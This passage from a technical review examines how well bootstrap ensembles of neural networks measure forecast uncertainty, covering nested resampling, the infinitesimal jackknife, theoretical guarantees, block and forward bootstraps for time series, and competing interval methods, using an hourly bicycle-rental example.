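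Finally, Heskes argues that including even an inaccurate confidence interval prevents a forecaster from severely overestimating accuracy in regions without data. In his simulation, the intervals widened steadily outside the range of the training inputs, while those of a simpler method stayed roughly constant. This is an advantage, but Heskes overstates it. Networks with the same structure may extrapolate in the same wrong way, and then the spread will be small even though the error is large.

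Meng and Li (2025) measured the effect directly in *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models*. They averaged networks trained on subsamples drawn without replacement, and repeated the procedure on 300 simulated data sets. With 400 cases of count data and about 120 cases per subsample, the average bias was −0.32, almost as large as the forecast's standard deviation of 0.35. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 88.6% of the time. Subsamples of about 220 cases reduced the bias to −0.14 and raised coverage to 94.3%, while the standard deviation hardly changed. A bootstrap resample contains about 63% of the distinct cases, so it probably has a similar but smaller effect.

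*Confidence Interval Construction and Conditional Variance Estimation with Dense ReLU Networks* (2024) compares intervals that allow for network bias with several bootstrap methods, including the naive bootstrap. The bias-aware intervals had better coverage and length, which the paper attributes to the other methods ignoring this bias.

### Errors that are not bell-shaped

The bell-curve assumption applies to both the forecast's error about the true mean and the noise. It is easier to defend for the forecast's error. Individual members may fall into distinct groups, for instance if training reaches one of two local minima and each member forecasts either 90 or 110 rentals. The average of 50 such members will usually have a distribution much closer to a bell curve than the individual forecasts do, provided the proportions of the two groups don't vary greatly from one data set to another.

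Averaging networks can't change the shape of the noise. If the noise follows an exponential distribution, which has a long tail on the high side, and the forecast itself has no error, an interval of 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the mean contains 92.9% of outcomes. That looks acceptable for a 90% interval, but all the misses are above the upper limit. A bicycle company that uses the upper limit to decide how many bicycles it needs would run short 7% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

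### Do resamples imitate new data?

A resample of 1,000 cases contains only about 632 distinct ones, whereas a new data set of 1,000 independent cases would contain 1,000. This difference hardly matters when a model has few parameters, but it matters a great deal when the number of parameters is a sizeable fraction of the number of cases.

Linear regression shows this most clearly. With 500 coefficients and 1,000 cases, the ratio of coefficients to distinct cases is 0.5 in the original data but about 0.79 in a resample. *An Adaptively Resized Parametric Bootstrap for Inference in High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2022) says the pairs bootstrap overstates both bias and standard error because of this inflated ratio. Fitting a resample is a harder problem than fitting the original data. With 700 coefficients, a resample would no longer determine a unique solution, although the original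 data would.

*Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* (2016) reports simulations at a ratio of 0.5 in which confidence intervals were 80% wider than necessary for bell-shaped inputs and up to 3.5 times the correct width for inputs with other distributions. Residual sampling, by contrast, sometimes produces intervals that are too narrow, according to *Diffusion Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Linear Models* (Liang and Ma, 2026).

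Neural networks usually use some form of regularization, which discourages extreme weights, so results for plain linear regression may not apply to them. *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression* (2024) studies ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large coefficients. With few cases per coefficient, the bootstrap still misestimated the variance, and a suitable penalty only partly fixed this. At the best penalty, resampling gave less uncertainty than an ideal calculation based on the true data-generating process. Whether resampling overestimates or underestimates uncertainty therefore depends on the penalty as well as the number of parameters.

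Paass found that the intervals were too narrow in his small network experiment. He knew the true mean for each of the 256 possible inputs, so he could count how often it lay between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the members' outputs. It did so 77% of the time with two hidden units, which matched the problem, and 70% of the time with three or four, against a nominal 80%. The spread was still usually large where the typical forecast was far from the truth. These percentages are rough because they come from one training set of 100 cases and 30 resamples.

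An LSTM, a common recurrent network, has about 4,400 weights if it has 32 units and one input per hour. With Petneházi's 12,000 sequences, it would have about 0.37 weights per sequence, or 0.58 in a resample. This ratio is only a guide, because dropout and early stopping limit how closely a network can fit the data, so its effective ratio is lower by an unknown amount.

Training can also cause the spread across runs to understate forecast error. Dybowski and Roberts list stopping training too early among the sources of a network's error. If every member of the ensemble stops too early, they may share the same error, and the spread won't include it, just as it doesn't include other bias.

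### Variances of group averages

Carney, Cunningham and Bhagwan (1999), in *Confidence and prediction intervals for neural network ensembles*, wanted an interval for the ensemble instead of for a single member. They argued that if one way of combining networks gives a more reliable forecast than another, its interval should be narrower. This is the right objection to the plain spread. Their remedy is the grouped variance from the previous section, which *Tight Prediction Intervals Using Expanded Interval Minimization* describes in detail. The forecaster trains 200 networks on separate resamples, splits them into eight groups of 25, and averages each group. The forecaster then draws 1,000 resamples from the eight averages, computes the variance of each, and takes the mean of those variances.

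If single members have a variance of 4 on a fixed data set, independent averages of 25 members have a variance of $4/25=0.16$. Resampling the eight averages adds no information about the data and lowers the expected variance estimate slightly, to about 0.14. But the bagged forecast of all 200 members has an error variance of $3+4/200=3.02$, more than 20 times as much. A nominal 90% confidence interval built from 0.14 would contain the true mean only about 28% of the time.

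Larger groups make the estimate worse. With 100 networks per group, the averages have a variance of 0.04, and that variance approaches zero as the groups grow, but the forecast's sampling error remains. The variance of group averages therefore measures how much an average of 25 networks would change with another batch of resamples, not how much it would change with new data.

Carney and colleagues nevertheless reported more accurate intervals in preliminary tests. The noise step could explain this for prediction intervals. If it uses left-out errors, it includes the roughly 3 units of variance that the group estimate misses, so overall coverage can be nearly right. The noise step can't explain any improvement in confidence intervals.

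The groups would be useful if the forecaster trained all 25 networks in a group on the same resample, from different starting weights, and used a different resample for each group. The group averages would then have a variance of $V_{\text{data}}+V_{\text{train}}/25=3.04$, which is the right variance for an average of 25 networks trained on the full data. The forecast would have to come from such an average, which would mean training 25 more networks. With only eight groups, the variance estimate would still be noisy.

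### Nested resampling and the infinitesimal jackknife

The general version of this idea is nested resampling. The forecaster resamples the data, builds a complete ensemble from that resample, and repeats this many times. The variance between the ensembles then estimates the variance of the averaged forecast. With 50 outer resamples and 50 networks for each, this requires 2,500 training runs. If the inner ensemble is also bagged, each network trains on a resample of a resample, which contains only about 47% of the distinct sequences. Huang and colleagues add that the two kinds of variability depend on each other, which makes the nested procedure delicate as well as computationally intensive.

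RoyChowdhury and Lam (2026), in *Enhancing Statistical-Computational Balance in Uncertainty Quantification of Bagging*, reduce the computation by applying the cheap bootstrap to the bagged forecast. With five outer resamples and 50 networks per ensemble, the forecaster trains 300 networks, counting the original 50. Their proof that the coverage is right in large samples requires, among other conditions, that the size of each network's training subsample grow more slowly than the fourth root of the number of available cases. This condition doesn't set a subsample size for any one data set, but it is severe. The fourth root of 12,000 is about 10, which is too few sequences to train a network on.

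Their guarantee also applies to the average output of models trained on subsamples of that size, not to the true mean of the outcome. The interval can therefore have perfect coverage of that average and still miss the true mean because of bias.

The infinitesimal jackknife needs no nesting. For each training sequence $i$, the forecaster computes the covariance, across members, between the number of times $N_{mi}$ that the sequence appears in resample $m$ and the member's output:

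$$C_i(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(N_{mi}-1)\big(\hat y_m(x)-\bar y(x)\big),\qquad \hat V_{\text{IJ}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}C_i(x)^2$$

If members whose resamples include a certain rainy Monday twice give much higher forecasts than members whose resamples omit it, the forecast depends heavily on that Monday, and a new data set without it would give a different result. For the average survival time of the seven mice, the covariance between the number of times a mouse appears in a resample and the resample's average is that mouse's difference from the mean divided by seven. The square root of the sum of these squared covariances is 23.4 days, which equals the bootstrap value from the first section. Starting weights are unrelated to which sequences a resample contains, so with enough members their effect disappears from the covariances. The method separates $V_{\text{data}}$ from $V_{\text{train}}$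 using ordinary bagged members.

This requires many members, however. With a spread of 4 and 50 members, chance inflates each squared covariance by about $4/50=0.08$ on average. Over 12,000 sequences, the excess adds up to 960, while the variance to be estimated is about 3. A correction can subtract the expected excess, but it leaves a random error with a standard deviation of about 12. According to RoyChowdhury and Lam, the number of members has to grow like $n^{3/2}$ without a correction and like $n$ with one.

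Meng and Li use a corrected version and increase the number of networks in proportion to the number of cases, training 1,400 networks for 700 cases in one simulation. In the count-data example with subsamples of 120, the correction lowered the average standard error from 0.43 to 0.36, close to the actual standard deviation of 0.35.

*Generalized Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements* (2026) proves a similar result for networks with independent starting weights, provided that the number of networks grows faster than the number of cases. Its variance estimate includes a separate term for the finite size of the ensemble, which is the members' variance divided by the number of members. In the running example, this term is $4/50=0.08$, which turned 12 into 12.08. The infinitesimal jackknife is thus better in principle than the plain spread, but it is impractical for an ensemble of 20 to 50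 networks.

### What theorems guarantee

A bootstrap method is consistent if its distribution approaches the true sampling distribution as the data grow. Paass gives two general requirements for consistency, that the estimate approaches the truth and that the bootstrap distribution changes smoothly with the distribution of the data. He cites proofs of consistency for the coefficients and predictions of linear regression, even when the noise varies with the input.

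Paass also cites a finding that resampling pairs fails for kernel smoothers, which forecast by averaging the outcomes of nearby inputs. The wild bootstrap works for them under some conditions. It keeps every input and generates new targets from random errors whose size matches the residual at that input. Paass proved nothing for networks himself, and he wrote that the theory needed more investigation, especially for nonlinear models.

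*Bootstrapping Neural Networks* (Franke and Neumann, 2000) gives consistency results for the distribution of a network's estimated parameters. The classical theory of such estimates has strict conditions, which *Construction of confidence intervals for neural networks based on least squares estimation* (Rivals and Personnaz, 2000) sets out for formula-based intervals. Some setting of the weights must reproduce the true mean, training must reach the lowest minimum of the error, each weight must have a distinguishable effect on the outputs, and the data must be plentiful relative to the number of weights. Rivals and Personnaz recommend training from several starting points and keeping only the best result, whereas bagging keeps every result, so its spread includes variation from the randomness of training.

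Recent proofs cover larger networks but still rely on strong assumptions about training. *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing* (2025) proves that the bootstrap is valid for deep networks, but defines each network as the exact minimizer of the squared error on its resample. Meng and Li allow approximate training, as long as each network's error is close enough to the lowest possible. They also assume that most weights are zero and that bias is negligible in large samples. They call this sparse network an idealization and suggest that dropout and weight penalties keep real networks close to it.

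Another way to avoid local minima is to change the network. *Uncertainty Quantification in CNN Through the Bootstrap of Convex Neural Networks* (2026) uses networks whose training problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one. Its theorems apply to linear networks, and it gives an argument for extending them to nonlinear ones. Paass's first requirement is that the minimizer approach the truth, and the paper points out that the intervals may still fail if it does not.

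In *Deep Bootstrap*, Chang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) keep the original inputs and generate new outcomes with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data. They bound the distance between the bootstrap distribution and the true sampling distribution, but this bound alone does not make an interval valid. Both distributions shrink towards a point as the data grow, so they would approach each other even if one were always twice as wide. Coverage depends on whether they still match when both are rescaled to offset the shrinking. Chang and colleagues state this as a separate condition for valid confidence intervals and do not derive it from their bound.

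*Random-weight networks* keep their hidden weights at random values and train only the output layer, which makes them much easier to analyse. Even for these networks, *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves* (2026) states that its theory does not establish that the bootstrap is valid, and tests the bootstrap only by simulation.

### Conditions that large networks break

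An overparameterized network has more weights than training cases, so the classical formula for the noise variance, which divides the sum of squared residuals by the number of cases minus the number of weights, has a negative denominator. Many different settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, so there is no single best setting for the estimates to approach, and where training stops depends on where it started. The members' outputs may still have a meaningful distribution, but theorems that assume a unique minimizer do not describe it. Such a network may also fit the noise in its resample almost perfectly, and the spread then depends partly on how training and regularization limit this overfitting.

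Huang and colleagues' theory requires very large networks. When the hidden layers are wide enough, each weight changes only slightly during training, and the network's output responds almost linearly to these changes. The trained network then equals a kernel regression plus a term that depends on the starting weights. To remove this term, the forecaster trains a second network from the same starting weights on artificial targets. These targets are the average output of untrained networks, which can be set to zero. The second network's output minus that average is the contribution of the starting weights, and the forecaster subtracts it from the first network's forecast.

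This removes $V_{\text{train}}$ without a large ensemble, so a bootstrap of the corrected forecast measures only $V_{\text{data}}$ and needs few resamples. In theory, one resample is enough, for a total of four training runs. The theorem gives exact coverage in large samples for the fit that the same procedure would reach with unlimited data. In 16 simulated settings, the 95% intervals contained the true mean 97% to 100% of the time. These simulations were fairly easy, with a nearly linear function, very little noise and a single test input.

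The conditions are far from ordinary practice. The theory assumes that training uses all the data at every step, continues indefinitely, and includes a penalty that pulls the weights towards their starting values. In the simulations, each hidden layer had 32 times as many units as there were training cases. Petneházi's recurrent networks had 32 units in total, used dropout and stopped after 128 epochs. Neither the classical nor the wide-network theorems cover his networks. Nearly all of these results also assume independent cases, whereas neighbouring sequences in a time series overlap.

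## Resampling data that are ordered in time

Unlike the seven mouse survival times in the first section, hourly rentals can't be reordered without destroying the patterns that a forecasting network learns from. If a forecaster drew single hours with replacement and joined them into a new series, a 16-hour input might start on a Monday morning and continue with a Saturday night from another year. Past values would then not help predict the next one, so a network could do no better than forecast the overall mean.

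Drawing whole sequences, as Petneházi does, keeps the 16 hours of each input in their original order, so the network can still learn how the recent past leads to the next hour. However, this method ignores the dependence between sequences. For example, it treats two sequences that end at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. on the same day as unrelated draws, although they share most of their values and perhaps the same rainstorm. Whether this matters depends mainly on the forecast errors.

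### When independent draws are enough

An autoregression forecasts a series from its own recent values. Each sequence is one row of data for such a model, so resampling sequences is the pairs bootstrap applied to a time series. Gonçalves and Kilian (2004), in *Bootstrapping autoregressions with conditional heteroskedasticity of unknown form*, proved that in large samples the pairs bootstrap gives the right distribution for the estimated coefficients of a linear autoregression. They assume that the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, and that the model includes the right number of past values. They also assume that the average error is zero whatever happened before, but they allow the size of the errors to depend on the past, so one volatile day can follow another.

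The reason is easiest to see with a single past value, $y_t=\phi y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$. The least-squares estimate of $\phi$ has the error

$$\hat\phi-\phi=\frac{\sum_t y_{t-1}\,\varepsilon_t}{\sum_t y_{t-1}^2}$$

Each term in the numerator is a past value times the error that followed it. For any two hours, the later error averages zero given everything before it, including the whole of the earlier term, so the two terms are uncorrelated. The variance of the sum is therefore the sum of the variances, just as for independent data. The pairs bootstrap ignores correlations between terms, but these are zero.

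In Gonçalves and Kilian's simulations, the pairs bootstrap needed a fair amount of data to give accurate intervals when the series was persistent. With $\phi=0.9$ and errors of constant variance, nominal 90% confidence intervals for $\phi$ had a coverage of 80% with 50 observations, 84% with 100 and 89% with 400. In another simulation, $\phi$ was zero but the variance of each error depended strongly on the previous error. With 400 observations, the pairs bootstrap had a coverage of 90%. A bootstrap that built new series from randomly drawn errors had a coverage of only 69%, because drawing the errors randomly broke the link between each error and the variance of the next.

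These results are for a coefficient in a linear model, and the theorem doesn't cover networks. The same cancellation should still occur in a network that is close to the true mean and has few weights relative to the data, since each weight then acts much like a coefficient. Local minima and overfitting remain problems, though.

### Correlated errors

The cancellation fails if one error helps to predict the next. In the extreme case, the model is a constant forecast equal to the average of the series. It leaves out all the dynamics, so all the dependence in the series ends up in its errors. If values $k$ hours apart have a correlation of $0.8^k$, the variance of the average of $n$ values is about

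$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}0.8^k\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+0.8}{1-0.8}=\frac{9\sigma^2}{n}$$

Independent resampling estimates the variance of the mean as $\sigma^2/n$, which is one ninth of the true variance, so the estimated standard error is one third of its true value. A nominal 90% confidence interval then contains the true mean only about 42% of the time. More data of the same kind don't improve this coverage, because the true variance and the estimate shrink at the same rate.

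A network that takes recent values as inputs should have much less correlated errors. If their correlation is 0.3 from one hour to the next and fades in the same way, the factor for the average error is 1.9 instead of 9. Omitted inputs are a likely cause of such correlation. Petneházi's network doesn't use weather as an input, so if rain keeps rentals low for six hours and earlier rentals only partly reflect the rain, its forecasts may be too high six times in a row.

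Even a perfect model has correlated errors if its targets lie several hours ahead. Fan, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered CPI Prediction Inference with Online Text Time Series*, forecast Chinese consumer prices with a linear autoregression. They show that the error of an $h$-step forecast is a weighted sum of the $h$ one-step errors up to the target, plus a part that vanishes with more data. With a single past value and a coefficient of 0.8, the error of a three-hour forecast is

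$$\varepsilon_{t+3}+0.8\,\varepsilon_{t+2}+0.64\,\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

The forecast made one hour later shares two of these three one-step errors, so the two forecast errors have a correlation of 0.64. Forecasts made two hours apart share one, and their errors have a correlation of 0.31. Independent resampling ignores these correlations and therefore understates the variance of the average error by a factor of 2.9.

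As the previous section showed, errors on left-out sequences can often correct prediction intervals for a spread that is too small. This correction may fail too when sequences overlap.

### Left-out sequences with neighbours in training

Each of the two sequences next to a left-out one shares 15 of its 16 input hours. If all $n$ draws missed a sequence, the probability that they also missed both of these neighbours is

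$$\left(1-\frac{2}{n-1}\right)^{n}\longrightarrow e^{-2}\approx 0.135$$

About 86% of left-out sequences have at least one adjacent sequence in the training set. The target value of a left-out sequence also appears among the inputs of the next 16 sequences.

Overlap makes the left-out errors too small if the network has fitted some of the noise and the noise is correlated. Suppose that a member's output for a left-out input includes 0.3 times the error $\varepsilon_{i+1}$ of the neighbouring target. With a correlation of $\rho$ between neighbouring errors, the squared left-out error averages

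$$E\big[(\varepsilon_i-0.3\,\varepsilon_{i+1})^2\big]=\sigma^2(1.09-0.6\rho)$$

For $\rho=0$ this is $1.09\sigma^2$, the same as for new data far from the training period. For $\rho=0.8$ it is $0.61\sigma^2$, which is 44% too small. An interval built from these errors would be too narrow for next month's forecasts, since those have no neighbours in the training data.

A matching condition applies to cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) show in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that ordinary cross-validation is valid for models whose only inputs are past values of the series, provided that the errors are uncorrelated. The same condition probably applies to left-out sequences. Petneházi uses the left-out sequences and a later test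 period for the same purpose, so he implicitly relies on it. A forecaster can check the condition by computing the correlation between successive errors in the later period.

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, tested a recurrent network on 1,462 daily temperature records. They cut the series into sequences either before or after splitting it into ten consecutive parts for cross-validation. Cutting first lets sequences near the edges of a part share values with the training data. With a lag step of three, cutting first lowered the typical error from 2.89 to 2.30, or by 20.5%.

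Overlap alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Reducing the typical error by 20.5% reduces the squared error by 37%, but with at most ten past values per input, only about a sixth of the test sequences could share values with the training data. The two procedures may also differ in other ways, so the experiment is weak evidence for the size of the overlap effect. It also doesn't directly test left-out sequences, which are scattered throughout the training data instead of grouped in long runs.

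### Drawing blocks of neighbouring sequences

A block bootstrap keeps neighbouring sequences together. In the moving-block version, the forecaster

1. cuts the series into $n$ sequences and chooses a block length $\ell$;
2. lists every run of $\ell$ consecutive sequences, including runs that overlap;
3. draws $n/\ell$ runs with replacement; and
4. trains one member on all the sequences in these runs.

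The forecaster has to cut the data into sequences before resampling. If the forecaster joined 48-hour blocks of raw data and then cut them into sequences, a third of the sequences would span a join and could jump, for example, from a July evening to a February morning.

For the average of the series with correlation $0.8^k$, the block bootstrap gives an expected variance of about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(9-\frac{40\,(1-0.8^{\ell})}{\ell}\right)$$

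Blocks of one sequence give a factor of 1, the same as independent draws. Blocks of 24 sequences give 7.3, and blocks of 168, a full week of hours, give 8.8. The factor stays below 9 because the bootstrap still treats the end of one block and the start of the next as independent.

Longer blocks also leave fewer blocks to draw from, which makes the variance estimate less reliable. The estimate's relative standard deviation is about $\sqrt{4\ell/(3n)}$. With 12,000 sequences, this is 5% for blocks of 24 and 14% for blocks of 168. A block length of about 71, or three days, minimizes the total squared error of the variance estimate. The best length grows with the cube root of $n$, so eight times as much data would only double it.

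This calculation uses the true correlations, which a forecaster has to estimate. Gonçalves and Kilian chose not to resample blocks of errors, partly because the results may be sensitive to the block length. They wrote that automatic rules for choosing the block length took a lot of computation and that little was known about the rules' accuracy in small samples. The right block length for a network depends on the correlation left in its errors, so a network with good inputs needs shorter blocks than the raw series would need.

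Blocks also make the left-out errors more trustworthy. A resample still omits about 37% of the sequences, but in long runs. With blocks of 71, only about 3% of left-out sequences have an adjacent sequence in training, compared with 86% for single draws. About a third of left-out sequences still share at least one value with some training sequence. To avoid this overlap, the forecaster can drop the 16 left-out sequences nearest to each end of a run before computing the errors.

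The stationary bootstrap uses blocks of random length. After each sequence, the forecaster jumps to a random place in the series with probability $1/\ell$ and otherwise takes the next sequence, returning to the beginning after the last one. The average block length is $\ell$, which the forecaster still has to choose. Random lengths make a join equally likely at every position, so the resampled series is itself stationary, whereas fixed blocks put joins at regular intervals.

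### Drawing whole series

With many separate series, such as the daily sales of 500 unrelated shops, the forecaster does not need to choose a block length. The forecaster draws 500 shops with replacement, keeps every sequence from each drawn shop, and trains one ensemble member on the result. This preserves all the dependence within a shop, however long it lasts, and sequences from a left-out shop share no values with the training data.

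Drawing sequences one at a time can greatly underestimate the variance of the average error when errors from the same shop are correlated, even weakly. Suppose each shop supplies 100 sequences, and any two errors from the same shop have a correlation of 0.1 because the network forecasts a little too high for some shops and too low for others. The variance of the average error is then $1+99\times0.1=10.9$ times as large as drawing sequences one at a time would give.

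The series have to be independent of one another, though. Rental stations in one city have the same weather and holidays, so 500 stations don't supply 500 independent histories. If a shock affects all of them, the forecaster should draw blocks of time and keep all the stations together within each block.

### Forecasting several steps ahead

A network trained to forecast the next hour can also forecast later hours if the forecaster feeds each forecast back in as an observation. Petneházi does this and calls it "a bit risky", because errors carry over from one step to the next. Another problem would remain even if the network were perfect.

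Suppose the network forecasts 100 rentals for the next hour, and the outcome will be 80 or 120 with equal probability. Demand drops off quickly after a slow hour but levels off after a busy one, because the stations run out of bicycles. The mean for the hour after that is 70 following an outcome of 80, 100 following 100, and 110 following 120. Feeding the forecast of 100 back in gives 100. The correct mean is $(70+110)/2=90$. In general, for a one-step mean function $f$ and noise $\varepsilon$,

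$$E\big[f(f(x)+\varepsilon)\big]\neq f\big(f(x)\big)$$

unless $f$ is linear or happens to balance out.

The remedy is to simulate the noise. The forecaster computes the next forecast, adds an error drawn at random from the network's past errors, feeds the sum back into the network, and repeats this until the desired hour. This makes one simulated path. After a thousand paths, the average of the end points is the forecast, and their 5th and 95th percentiles are the limits of a 90% interval.

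Wu and Politis (2023), in *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models*, compared forecasting methods on 5,000 simulated series from a logarithmic model with standard normal noise. One step ahead, all methods had a mean squared error of about 0.96. Five steps ahead, feeding forecasts back into the true model gave an error of 1.63, while averaging simulated paths from it gave 1.22. Averaging paths from a model estimated on 400 observations also gave 1.22, so including the noise mattered far more than knowing the exact parameters.

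These paths include the noise but not the fitted model's error, so the intervals tend to be too narrow when the series is short. With 50 observations, nominal 95% intervals of this kind covered only about 85% of outcomes five steps ahead in one of Wu and Politis's seven models and about 89% in another. A simple way to include the model error with a bagged ensemble is to run each path through one randomly chosen member. Each path should keep the same member throughout, because a fitted model's error persists from step to step and switching members would average out much of it.

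### The forward bootstrap

Wu and Politis handle the error of the fitted model with a forward bootstrap, which generates new series and fits the model again. Wu (2026), in *Prediction Inference of Time Series with Standard ReLU Deep Neural Networks*, applies this method to ordinary layered networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

1. Train a network on the observed series, compute its errors on the training data, and subtract their average.
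2. Start from a random stretch of the observed series and generate an artificial one. Each new value is the network's forecast plus a randomly drawn error. Drop the first 100 values so that the starting point no longer matters.
3. Train a second network on the artificial series.
4. Go back to the latest real observations and forecast from them with the second network, averaging simulated paths.
5. From the same observations, generate one artificial future with the first network and newly drawn errors.
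6. Record the artificial future minus the second network's forecast.

Wu repeats steps 2 to 6 a thousand times in most simulations. Adding the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded differences to the first network's real forecast gives the limits of a 95% interval.

In these steps, the first network stands in for the unknown real process. The second network is trained on a finite, noisy series from the first, just as the first was trained on a finite, noisy series from the real process. Each recorded difference therefore contains both noise and estimation error, so the forecaster doesn't need a separate network for the noise. Both the artificial future and the forecast start from the latest real observations, because the size of the error may depend on the current situation.

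Like residual sampling, the method assumes that the errors have the same distribution at every hour. This assumption reduced coverage to 69% in Gonçalves and Kilian's simulation. Wu and Politis describe a version that models the variance, and *Assessing the Predictions of Dynamic Neural Networks* describes one in which the error distribution depends on how much training data lie nearby.

Training errors are usually too small, so Wu and Politis also compute each error from a model fitted without that observation, which improved coverage in small samples. Refitting a network for every observation would take far too long, but a block bootstrap could instead use each network's errors on the observations left out of its resample.

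Bias is harder to fix. If the first network flattens the rush-hour peak, the artificial series has a lower peak, so the second network has less to flatten. The recorded differences then understate the original bias. *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap* (2023) finds that, for flexible models other than networks, a multi-step interval must correct for such bias to capture the estimation error.

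### What Wu proves and what the simulations show

Wu's theorems require a stationary series in which each value is a smooth function of a fixed number of past values plus independent noise. The influence of the past must fade exponentially, and extreme values must be rare. The network may grow with the data but must have fewer weights than observations, and training must come close to the lowest possible squared error. Hourly rentals aren't stationary because their mean changes with the time of day, so a forecaster would have to remove the daily cycle first.

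Under these and some further technical conditions, the network approaches the true mean, and intervals from simulated paths have the right coverage in large samples at any fixed number of steps ahead. The long-run distribution of the artificial series also approaches that of the real one. For the full forward bootstrap, Wu has to assume that the network's rescaled estimation error converges to a fixed distribution as the data grow. Wu says no theorem establishes this for such networks on dependent data. The proof therefore does not show whether disagreement between retrained networks measures forecast error.

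Wu then simulated 1,000 series for each of three models and three lengths. The table gives the coverage, in percent, of the networks' nominal 95% intervals.

| Past values that matter | Length of series | Simulated paths, 1 step | Forward bootstrap, 1 step | Forward bootstrap, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 89.7 |
| 1 | 200 | 93.5 | 93.2 | 94.2 |
| 1 | 500 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
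| 5 | 50 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 93.8 |
| 5 | 200 | 87.7 | 89.5 | 91.6 |
| 5 | 500 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 93.1 |
| 10 | 50 | 89.7 | 91.8 | 93.6 |
| 10 | 200 | 84.8 | 86.6 | 89.6 |
| 10 | 500 | 96.1 | 95.5 | 94.5 |

Retraining on artificial series usually raises coverage one step ahead by one to three points, which isn't always enough. With ten past values, coverage is worse for 200 observations than for 50, probably because of overfitting. In this model, the noise has a variance of 1 and the predictable part a variance of about 0.5, so a constant forecast would have a mean squared error of about 1.5. The networks trained on 200 observations did worse, with an error of 1.81.

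Wu changed the training settings for 500 observations to save computing time. These networks made about 500 weight updates each and had a mean squared error of 1.36, while the networks trained on 200 observations made about 2,000 updates each. Shorter training may explain the better coverage with 500 observations as much as the additional data do.

Coverage was lower still on real data. Wu took seven series from the M4 forecasting competition, replaced each value with its change from the previous one, and trained on moving windows of 50 or 100 values. When the network used one past value, forward-bootstrap intervals had an average coverage of 91% with the shorter window and 89% with the longer one, over forecasts one to five steps ahead. With ten past values, coverage fell to 80% and 62%. The longer window did worse in both cases, which is hard to explain by a shortage of data. Overfitting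 could be responsible again, or the series may have changed within the longer window.

### Changes that the data do not contain

Every scheme in this section assumes that the future will behave like the past. Blocks and whole series come from the record, and the forward bootstrap generates its series from a network trained on that record. If a city doubles its number of rental stations next spring, all the members will have learned the old level of demand. Their forecasts may be close together but far too low, and neither the spread nor the left-out errors will reveal the problem. Taking differences, as Wu does, removes a steady trend, and retraining on recent data helps the networks adjust after a change, but resampling cannot add a new regime to the members' training data before the first observations from it arrive.

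## Experiments comparing the bootstrap with other interval methods

Bootstrapping a network takes 20 to 50 training runs, while several other methods can produce an interval from one. Researchers have compared these methods since the 1990s, mostly on independent data, so the problem of overlapping sequences seldom arises. They have reached different conclusions about which method is best, partly because their experiments measure different things.

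### The rival methods

The delta method replaces the trained network with a linear approximation. Near the trained weights, a small change in the weights changes the output by roughly the gradient $g(x)$ times that change. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of half the sum of squared errors. If the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is the same for every input, the variance of the output is about

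$$\hat V(x)=\sigma^2\,g(x)^{\top}H^{-1}g(x)$$

For a model $\hat y=wx$ with a single weight $w$, the gradient is $x$ and the Hessian is the sum of the squared inputs. With ten training cases, five at $x=1$ and five at $x=3$, the squared inputs sum to 50. If the noise variance is 9, the forecast at $x=3$ has a variance of $9\times9/50=1.62$.

The forecaster needs only one trained network but has to invert the Hessian, which has a row and a column for every weight. For a recurrent network with 4,400 weights, the Hessian would have more than 19 million entries. Dybowski and Roberts warn that the inversion can fail.

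The sandwich estimator drops the assumption of constant noise. It places the squared error $e_i^2$ of each training case between two inverse Hessians:

$$\hat V(x)=g(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\Big(\sum_i e_i^2\,g(x_i)g(x_i)^{\top}\Big)H^{-1}g(x)$$

Suppose the noise variance in the example is 1 at $x=1$ and 17 at $x=3$, which still averages 9. The delta method again gives 1.62 at $x=3$, but the true variance is higher, at 2.77, because the noisy cases have the most influence on the slope. The sandwich estimator gives about the right value if there are enough data. Like the delta method, it measures only the variation around one set of trained weights and doesn't account for other minima that training might have reached.

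The Bayesian approximation begins with a probability distribution over the weights, updates it with the data, and replaces the result with a bell curve around the most probable weights. The variance of an outcome is then

$$\frac{1}{\beta}+g(x)^{\top}A^{-1}g(x)$$

where $1/\beta$ is the noise variance and $A$ is the Hessian of an error function that includes a penalty on large weights. The last term is the delta formula with this penalty added, which makes the variance smaller. Dybowski and Roberts describe an experiment on 100 artificial data sets of ten points each, in which a Bayesian method estimated the noise variance better than maximum likelihood did.

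A mean-variance network has one output for the mean and another for the noise variance. Nix and Weigend trained both outputs jointly on the likelihood loss that Heskes later used for a separate noise network. This loss divides each squared error by the estimated variance, so noisy regions have less influence on the fit. However, the method treats the estimated mean as exact and estimates the noise from training errors, which are usually too small.

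Direct bound estimation trains a network to output an interval's lower and upper limits. Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues (2011) introduced it as LUBE in *Lower upper bound estimation method for construction of neural network-based prediction intervals*. Their version searches for weights by simulated annealing, which makes random changes and keeps mostly those that improve the result. Later versions use ordinary training. Morales and Sheppard (2025) developed another network that generates intervals in *Dual Accuracy-Quality-Driven Neural Network for Prediction Interval Generation*. It gave narrower intervals than three other neural-network methods while maintaining the nominal coverage on one synthetic data set, eight benchmarks and a set of crop yields.

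### Tibshirani's comparison of standard errors

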